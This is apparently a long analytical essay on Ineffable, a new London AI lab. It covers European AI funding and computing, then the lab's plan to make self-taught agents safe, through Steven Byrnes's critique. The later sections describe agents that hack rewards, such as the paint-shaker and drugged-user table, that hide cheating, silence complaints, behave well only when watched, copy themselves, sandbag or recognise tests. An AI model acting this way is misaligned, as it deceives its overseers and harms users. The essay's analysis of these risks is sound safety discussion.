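Ineffable is five months old, so it is fairer to compare it with other new laboratories than with OpenAI, which was already earning $2 billion a month in March. Among new laboratories, Ineffable and AMI look strong, with two of the four largest seed rounds anywhere. But Europe was already close to the United States at this stage. Dealroom and Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026), a March study by a start-up database and a Dutch technology investor, finds that European AI companies start out roughly level with American ones and fall behind as they grow. At the middle stage, which the study calls "breakout", American companies receive three times as much money. At the late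 stage, American companies received $141 billion in 2025 and European companies $12 billion. (The study calls this a ninefold gap, but its own figures make it nearly twelvefold.) Prosus wants European pension funds to put more into venture capital, so it has an interest in making the gap look alarming, though nobody seriously disputes that it is large.

Mistral has gone further than any other European company that builds language models. It raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes the deal as the largest equity round by a European technology company. In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is about 50 times Mistral's valuation, and OpenAI raised about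 three times as much as Mistral did.

### Europe's share of the money

AI companies in the United States received about 75 per cent ($194 billion) of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD. Companies in the EU received 6 per cent ($15.8 billion) and British companies 5 per cent ($13.8 billion). That works out to about $570 per person in the United States, $35 in the EU and $200 in Britain.

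Dealroom and Prosus, who count Britain as part of Europe, put the European share at 11 per cent since 2023, which agrees well with the OECD's figures. But their total for 2025 is $21.8 billion, while the OECD's EU and British figures add up to $29.6 billion. The two sources evidently count different companies or deals, so shares are safer to compare than amounts.

A few American deals can change these shares a lot. Adding Ineffable's round to the OECD's totals for 2025 would raise the combined British and EU share from 11.4 to 11.8 per cent. Adding OpenAI's $122 billion as well would cut it to 8 per cent, even though European companies would have raised the same amount.

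European start-up funding has been growing. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) cites the $81 billion total from a November report by the venture firm Atomico, which covers start-ups of every kind. The consultancy KPMG (2026) counted a record number of European venture deals above $1 billion in the first quarter, before Ineffable's announcement. According to both, the money was concentrated in a few companies. European AI companies raised €5.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Tech.eu (2026). If that total includes both AMI and Ineffable, their seed rounds made up nearly a third.

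So the hopeful reading holds for a few famous researchers. The third-largest round on Dealroom and Prosus's list of Europe's ten largest seed rounds is $220 million, about a fifth the size of Ineffable's. A gifted but unknown European researcher can't conclude much from what David Silver raised.

### Why American firms led the round

European venture funds are too small to lead a round like this. They raised €3.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the median fund was €85 million, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026). The largest fund to close that quarter, which invests in cutting carbon emissions, had €387 million, while Ineffable's round came to about €940 million. A cautious fund might put a tenth of its money into one company, so it would need €3 billion to lead a round with €300 million. That is nearly as much as all European venture funds raised that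 quarter.

Europe has money to invest in AI. The OECD (2026) found that British investors supplied $20.7 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, about 50% more than British AI companies raised from all investors, though some of it may be foreign money that firms manage from London. But Britain lacks firms prepared to put hundreds of millions of dollars into one laboratory with no product.

American AI companies take foreign money too. They raised $194 billion in 2025, while American investors supplied about $124 billion to AI companies worldwide. At least $70 billion of the American companies' funding therefore came from foreign investors or from investors whose country the OECD could not identify. Japan's SoftBank put $30 billion into OpenAI's March round, and OpenAI is still generally considered American. Foreign investment is weak evidence of dependence when a company could have raised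 the money from other investors. Ineffable probably could have, since a dozen or more investors joined its round.

### Computing and models

A supplier of computing is much harder to replace. Dealroom and Prosus, using data on chip clusters from Epoch AI, estimate that Europe has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Europe has about 16 per cent of the world's data centres, but most of those were not built to train AI. The computing estimate is approximate because it depends on which clusters Epoch AI could find. It is also based on where the machines are, not who owns them, so a cluster that Google owned in Finland would count as European.

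The European Commission plans to spend €20 billion on four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. At their planned rate, the four American companies would spend that much in less than two weeks. Britain is outside the EU, so a London company can't count on using these machines.

In the same study, Mistral is the only European organisation with a notable language model. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets at least one of several tests, such as advancing the state of the art or being very widely cited or used. The study's data are from 2024, which is old in this field. The gap in AI researchers is far smaller, with about 50,000 working in Europe and 56,000 in the United States. However, the three largest employers of AI specialists in Europe are American technology companies.

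### Would a lab without pre-training need less computing?

If Silver's method needed less computing than a language model does, it would suit a region that has little. Ineffable does save the cost of pre-training, which researchers estimate with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Pre-training a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 6.25 million hours, which would cost about $19 million at $3 an hour, or less than 2 per cent of Ineffable's round. The largest laboratories spend far more because they train bigger models and make many trial runs, but a new lab that skipped pre-training could still have to pay nearly all of its computing bill.

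Generating the experience that replaces the text takes a lot of computing. Over the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run, at roughly 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the network evaluated about 9 trillion positions. A network of that size needs some 34 billion operations per position, so the games took about 3 × 10²³ operations in all. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the rule above also comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. AlphaGo Zero therefore used about as much computing to learn one board game as GPT-3 used to learn to write passably about almost anything.

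Better algorithms could change this. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, overtook Facebook's copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computing, partly by using knowledge specific to Go. Ineffable has hired people who are good at finding such savings. It also has no customers to serve, so it can put a larger share of its chips into research than OpenAI, which has to reserve much of its computing for more than 900 million weekly users.

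Still, the company doesn't claim to need less computing. Its joint press release with Google Cloud describes learning from experience as "requiring enormous computational scale". Google was selling the computing and had a reason to stress this, but Silver's choice of one of the largest clusters of its kind also suggests that the company needs a lot of it. At $3 an hour per chip, $1.1 billion would rent about 14,000 chips for three years, a seventh of the number planned for one gigafactory. The newest chips probably cost more, so the real number would be lower.

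The companies have not disclosed the price, the number of chips, the length of the agreement or the location of the data centre. It is also unclear how much Ineffable depends on Google. Computer Weekly called Google the "exclusive" infrastructure partner, but the word in the press release is "preferred", which would leave Ineffable free to rent from other providers.

### What makes a laboratory European

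The two readings differ on whether a company is European because of where its people work, who owns it, or whose computers it uses. If a researcher leaves Google DeepMind's London office for Ineffable, Europe has as many AI researchers as before. By ownership, Europe has gained, because the researcher has moved from a Californian company to one that a British resident appears to control. By computing, nothing has changed, because the researcher still uses Google's machines.

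Dealroom and Prosus switch between these tests without saying so. They go by workplace when they list Europe's contributions to AI, including DeepMind because it is in London and Meta's Llama models because researchers in Paris invented them. This makes Europe look like a leading power in AI. For notable language models they go by ownership, which leaves Mistral as the only European company and excludes Google's Gemini, although DeepMind helps build it in London.

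Mistral sells itself as a "sovereign" alternative, but its definition of sovereignty does not cover ownership. The definition has four parts: the customer's data stay within the customer's organisation, the customer can control and adapt the model, the computing is private and predictable, and the customer can inspect and control the finished system. An American model that a French bank ran on its own machines could meet all four conditions. The omission of ownership is convenient for Mistral, because Samsung, a South Korean company, led its latest round, and Nvidia and several American venture firms are shareholders.

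Ownership also changes as a company raises more money. Silver and the other early shareholders kept about 78.4 per cent of Ineffable after the seed round. Two more rounds that each sold a fifth of the company would leave them with just over 50 per cent, and a third would leave them with 40 per cent. Silver could keep control for longer if his shares carried extra votes. But unless European investors buy a good part of the new shares, a company that succeeds and keeps raising money is likely to become mostly foreign-owned, even if nobody decides that it should.

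The test of machines is the strictest, and no laboratory passes it completely. American AI companies rely on chips from factories in Taiwan, and those factories rely on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company and a shareholder in Mistral, can make. This mutual dependence gives Europe some bargaining power, but it would not help Ineffable much in a dispute. A cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, while a ban on new Dutch machines would take months or years to hurt American companies.

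Which test to use depends on the concern. For jobs, skills and future founders, the test is where people work, and the hopeful reading is right because Silver and his staff are in London and American investors are paying them to stay there. For profits, the test is ownership, which is British for now. For the risk that a foreign government or company could switch off the research, the test is the machines, and nothing about the round is reassuring on that point.

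### What would favour each reading

If a European investor led Ineffable's next round, that would be strong evidence for the hopeful reading, since European money has usually run short at that stage. Mistral's round, which the Scaleup Europe Fund helped to lead, is a partial precedent. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund as the European Commission's, and EQT, whose venture arm backed Ineffable, manages it. If American firms led again and the headquarters moved to California, the doubters would have been right about who benefits in the end.

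Hiring should provide evidence sooner. The net flow of AI specialists from Europe to the United States is at its lowest in a decade, according to Dealroom and Prosus, who call this a turning tide, but Europe is still losing more specialists than it gains. It would be better evidence if large numbers of researchers left Californian laboratories for London or Paris, or if former Ineffable staff started companies nearby, much as Mistral's founders did after training at Google and Meta. New labs in London may also be growing at DeepMind's expense. Kahn reports that so many well-known researchers have left DeepMind for rivals that some people think it is struggling.

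There would be less reason to doubt Europe's place in frontier AI if its share of computing rose well above 5 per cent and European companies ran the new clusters. Doubts would weaken further if Ineffable signed a second supplier or got a striking result from a modest number of chips. They would grow if a result needed ten times as much computing as the company has now, because Silver would then have to ask the American technology companies for it.

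The last thing to look for is whether less famous founders can raise large sums too. In the week Ineffable announced its round, European technology companies made more than 65 deals worth over €2.2 billion, and Ineffable's made up about two-fifths of that total. That same week SPRIND, a German government agency for high-risk innovation, opened a €125 million competition for new approaches to AI, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with $1.1B, Nebius buys Eigen AI in $643M deal*. The prize money is about an eighth of what Silver raised. If several of the winners are still in Europe in five years, with European investors and more than a few hundred chips each, they will be better evidence of a change than another billion-dollar round for a famous founder.

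## Whether a self-taught superintelligence could be made safe

In AI research, "alignment" means making a system pursue what people actually want. Language model developers rely on human examples and human approval to do this, but Ineffable plans to use much less of both. Silver has publicly accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, lists him as a signatory of its 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

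### The company's case

Silver's main safety argument is that he can watch his agents while they are still in a simulation. Developers could see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones, before it can affect anybody outside. "We can actually see what kind of behavior emerges from this", he told WIRED. This is an advantage over a first trial in the world, because engineers can pause a simulation, copy it and replay the same scene thousands of times with small changes. They could test whether a strong agent robs weak ones when it has the chance, which matters because people would be weak compared with a superintelligence.

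Ravi Mhatre, a cofounder of Lightspeed, told WIRED that he had pressed Silver on safety. He believes the approach may be a better way to build aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. This argument has some merit, since human writing is full of lies, threats and manipulation, and a model that predicts it well has to learn how they work.

But an agent can learn to deceive without human examples. Silver and Sutton list poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, among the games that reinforcement learning has mastered through self-play. Programs for both games learned to bluff because it helped them win. Bluffing is harmless in these games, but an agent could learn deception in the same way wherever it helps the agent achieve its goal. An agent trained without human text also misses all the examples of honesty and kindness in that text.

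The investors offer little technical detail about safety. Lightspeed's announcement has a passage on the subject, but it relies on Silver's character and names no technical measure. Huang and Lin don't discuss safety, and they present "non-human strategies" for reasoning as an attraction.

### Rewards that users can correct

The "Era of Experience" essay comes closest to a technical plan. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent optimizing one fixed signal, such as heart rate or profit, would be hard to steer, so they outline a reward that changes with the user's wishes.

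The user begins by stating a goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network picks out relevant measurements, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and combines them into a single number. The agent learns by trial and error to raise that number. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and further training adjusts the network so that it rewards what the user wanted. With only two signals, a very simple version would be

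R = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep

where R is the reward and the weights, w₁ and w₂, set how much each signal counts. The agent changes its behaviour to raise R, and the user's feedback changes the weights. Silver and Sutton call this "bi-level optimisation". Measurements arrive all day without any effort from the user, so a little feedback can guide a lot of learning.

Silver and Sutton expect several safety benefits. An agent that never stops learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change course. Users could also correct a bad reward before it did much damage. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI turns all the earth's resources into paperclips. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern could change the AI's reward long before then. They also say that experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow down any AI that was improving itself.

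The time that real-world experiments take would hardly slow progress at Ineffable, which wants to train its agents in simulation partly because simulation is fast. A new drug would still need real trials, but an agent could become much better at planning or persuasion overnight.

Silver and Sutton write that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, that systems that don't think like humans may be harder to interpret, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". On a DeepMind podcast, Silver said of the feedback idea, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers".

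### Byrnes's objection

Soon after the essay appeared, Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, published a long reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, not language models, but he thinks their plan for steering such agents would produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates only when it serves its own ends.

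Byrnes's argument starts from the familiar problem that an agent pursues the reward its programmers wrote, which may not match the result they wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, one agent scored points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the race. Developers normally fix this by stopping the agent, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes agrees that this works well now and will keep working for some time.

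Byrnes expects this approach to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent would plan around a programmer who might switch it off, just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It could behave well while people were watching and secretly copy itself to other machines. Clumsy early attempts might give it away, but Byrnes fears that developers would train those signs out and believe they had solved the problem.

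Even a well-written reward might not give the agent the right goals. An agent chooses between plans by using its learned forecast of reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to judge it bad, even though it would feel good. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the drug's pleasure, in effect editing their own reward. That is sensible for a person, but a programmer could not rely on a reward that the agent might rewrite. Training usually corrects a bad forecast after the agent has acted on it, which would be too late if the agent had already escaped.

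Byrnes also explains why he would not expect such an agent to be kind. Pre-training teaches a language model to imitate what it reads, so a model trained on mostly decent human writing tends to write decently. A reinforcement learning agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns what the queue is for and what happens to people who join it, but it does not learn to want to wait its turn. Most people care about fitting in, which Byrnes attributes to innate drives, and nobody knows how to write those drives into a reward.

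He therefore thinks the pleasant manner of today's language models is modest evidence that they are safe, and that the superlearner would give no such evidence. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that programmers have to write these rewards in code rather than ordinary language, which he expects to bring back failures that language models now mostly avoid.

### A fitness assistant that cheats

Two of Byrnes's examples, a step tracker attached to a paint shaker and a user drugged to sleep longer, show what could go wrong with the formula above. The table uses invented figures, with steps in units of 10,000, sleep in units of eight hours, and a weight of 0.5 for each.

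| What the assistant does | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep | Daily reward, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Daily reward, weights 0.02 and 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user | 8,000 | 7.2 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Attaches the tracker to a paint shaker | 60,000 | 6 | 3.38 | 0.86 |
| Drugs the user | 1,000 | 12 | 0.80 | 1.47 |

With equal weights, the paint shaker easily scores highest. The user finds out and complains, and the training cuts the weight on steps to 2 per cent. Coaching now scores higher than the paint shaker, as Silver and Sutton would hope, but drugging the user scores higher than both. No pair of weights that adds up to 1 makes coaching the best plan, because coaching outscores the paint shaker only if steps have less than about 3 per cent of the weight, and outscores the drug only if they have more than 46 per cent.

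Byrnes objects to the whole scheme, arguing that a clever method of choosing between rewards doesn't help if every available reward encourages something dangerous. He calls the set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit".

A designer would do better than two weights, for example by not counting steps above 10,000 or sleep above eight hours. But with equal weights, an assistant that shook the tracker and drugged the user to sleep for exactly eight hours would still score 1, compared with 0.85 for coaching. Adding more signals, such as a doctor's examination, would make cheating harder, and that may well be enough against an agent of ordinary ability.

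A more capable agent could interfere with the user's complaint. Over 100 days, the agent would earn a reward of about 338 by using the paint shaker at the original weights, but only about 90 by coaching at the corrected ones. It would therefore gain nearly 250 by keeping the user quiet. It could hide the tracker, lie about the exercise or enter the satisfaction score itself. If the designers made reported satisfaction the whole reward, the agent would have even more reason to control the reports.

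### How far the objection goes

Commenters on Byrnes's post at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, raised doubts. One suggested that developers may have to solve reward cheating anyway, since an agent that cheats in training never learns the skill they wanted. Developers would then build the tools for alignment in the course of making agents more capable. Byrnes replied that developers will fix flagrant cheating with their usual methods, but that this lets agents become more capable without stopping cheating that a clever agent hides.

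Another reader pointed out that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that gave them the feeling of having proved a famous theorem. People learn partly from reward, yet many care more about the theorem than the feeling, so some method of learning must produce minds like that. Byrnes does not dispute that a solution probably exists. He is looking for one in the human brain, and says nobody has a plan yet.

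An agent whose goals extend only an hour ahead has no reason to plot for years, but it also can't carry out the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want from it. Researchers at DeepMind have studied a method called MONA, which rewards an agent for each step according to a supervisor's view of where that step will lead. This resembles the expert approval that Silver and Sutton reject because it limits what an agent can discover, but the same limit also rules out many harmful surprises.

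Byrnes is more certain than his evidence allows. He writes that people can be "all-but-certain" that a seemingly nice agent of this kind is only pretending, though nobody has built one. His prediction concerns an agent that plans well in the real world. A system that only proved theorems inside a closed simulation would have much less to gain from deceiving its owners. Ineffable hopes to build something far more general, so Byrnes's objection applies to its goal even if not to its early experiments.

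### What developers could learn from a simulation

An agent trained entirely in simulation might be easier to test than a language model. It would never have read about AI safety tests and would have no reason to suspect that anybody was watching. This advantage would shrink once developers connected the agent to the real world, which they would have to do to make it useful outside mathematics and software.

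Good behaviour in many trials is also limited evidence of safety. If an agent did no harm in 10,000 independent trials, developers could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of harm was below about 0.03 per cent (3 divided by 10,000). At that rate, it could still commit up to about 300 harmful acts in a million decisions, and the estimate applies only to situations like those the developers tested.

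An agent may also treat weaker agents well because it benefits from doing so. Byrnes argues that if cooperation is in an agent's interest in 95 per cent of situations, it will learn to cooperate in those and has no reason to do so in the other 5 per cent. The most informative trials would therefore be ones where the agent could safely gain from betrayal. But if developers punished betrayal in those trials, the agent might only learn to recognise the trials.

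The superlearner is supposed to go on learning after its release. New experience could make it safer or less safe than the version developers had tested, so they would need to keep testing it for as long as it kept learning.

### Evidence from language models

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so those models offer some early evidence. In his 2025 post, Byrnes wrote that the models showed small but increasing amounts of sociopathic behaviour as this training came to account for more of their abilities.

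Byrnes also thought that these models owed most of their abilities to pre-training, so they are only a rough guide to a system without it. If he is right about what causes the behaviour, it should be worse in a system that learns everything from reward.

Some faults of language models may not transfer to Ineffable's system. A hypothetical language model might secretly do worse work on safety research because it had ethical doubts about the tasks. It could have learned its ideas about ethics from human writing. A superlearner trained without human data would be unlikely to have the same doubts, but it could still learn to hold back effort or hide what it was doing if its rewards favoured that.

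Finding such a fault might be harder at Ineffable. Because a language model understands English, its developers could describe the same kind of task to it in two ways and compare the results. They could also read what the model wrote as it worked. Ineffable's researchers would have to build matching situations inside the simulation and work out the agent's intentions from its actions, or from numbers inside its network.

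A language model might read a plain description of the user's goal and judge whether the agent had met it, so the programmers would not have to put everything into code. This might catch the paint shaker. But it would bring human data back into the training, and an agent that practised against the judge millions of times could learn to fool it.

### Replies and the missing safety policy

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him. Sutton has also argued in a talk that people fear AIs that don't exist yet, and asked whether the threat is a property of the machines or something people project onto them. Byrnes finds this inconsistent, since the essay itself makes predictions about AIs that don't exist yet by reasoning about how they would learn. He is right that people can reason about the dangers of those AIs in the same way.

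Neither Silver nor Ineffable seems to have published an answer to Byrnes. The company does not appear to have published a safety policy either, such as a list of dangerous abilities to test for or conditions for stopping training. According to the website Doolpa (2026), Ineffable states on its site that it believes superintelligence is "Beneficial" and will arrive within years. Byrnes disputes that it will be beneficial.

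None of the six cofounders Ineffable named in September works mainly on safety, judging by the roles Kahn lists. The company has 20 people, so it may not have separate departments, and others there could be working on safety. Its system is also at an early stage. But Silver hopes for superintelligence within three years, a short time to solve a problem that Byrnes says nobody knows how to solve.

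### Silver's pledge and the company's governance

Silver has promised to give away all the money he makes from his shares in Ineffable. Tech.eu reported that he made the promise through Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate. He told WIRED that the money would go to charities that "save as many lives as possible". If he owns at least 75 per cent of the company, as the register suggests, his shares were worth at least $3.8 billion on paper in April.

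Founders Pledge describes its usual pledge as legally binding, but Silver does not seem to have published the terms of his own. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, and that a company filing describes their pledge as voluntary and revocable. Silver has promised a larger share, and his pledge may be more binding.

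The pledge covers only what Silver receives for his shares, not the company's profits or other investors' returns. It doesn't govern what Ineffable builds, how it tests its system or when it releases it.

Silver's charitable pledge weakens one motive for recklessness, because he would not get richer by rushing. He might still want to be first, and if he expects every billion dollars to save many lives, he has a generous reason to hurry. Fulfilling the pledge would also reduce his control of the company, because he has to sell shares to raise the money and loses their votes when he does. Keeping control would mean delaying most of the gift.

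Little is public about who could overrule Silver. Index Ventures says it "pushed hard on governance" before investing and was impressed by his answers, but doesn't say what they were. Under British law, a shareholder with most of the votes can normally appoint and remove directors. Rose left the board in July, so Silver may have been the only director since. Investors in a round this large usually get a board seat or a veto over some decisions. The company's articles of association, which anyone can read at Companies House, may show some of these rights, but a separate shareholders' agreement would be private. Investors tend to use such rights to protect their money rather than the public.

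Anthropic has tried a different arrangement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a group of outside experts who gradually gain the power to elect most of the company's board. All three advised Anthropic as lawyers, so their account is friendly, and nobody knows how the trust would act in a crisis. Ineffable does not seem to have announced anything similar. For now the main safeguard is Silver's judgement, which would be no protection if he made a mistake or lost control of the company.

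### A public stake and human control

The British state owns a small part of Ineffable, probably less than one per cent. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the statement, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses.

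The two positions don't have to conflict. Learning without human data is different from acting without human control. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games, but its developers chose its reward and could switch it off at any time. A government can also own shares in a company and regulate it, as many do with banks and energy firms. The difficulty comes later, if Ineffable builds agents that act alone for months and learn faster than anyone can check. Silver and Sutton themselves say people would then have fewer chances to intervene.

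The government does not appear to have explained how its investment fits with Burnham's statement. When Sovereign AI announced the deal in April, ministers talked about growth, British talent and the speed of the fund. Kanishka Narayan, Minister for AI and Online Safety, promised Silver "the full support of the British state". The word "safety" appears in the announcement only in Narayan's job title, and the announcement does not mention a safety condition.

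Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so new legislation may take some time. Until then, the government could ask Ineffable to do voluntarily what it wants other countries to require, starting with a published safety plan and independent tests. It could also make its offer of free supercomputer time conditional on both, though a company with $1.1 billion could easily turn the offer down.
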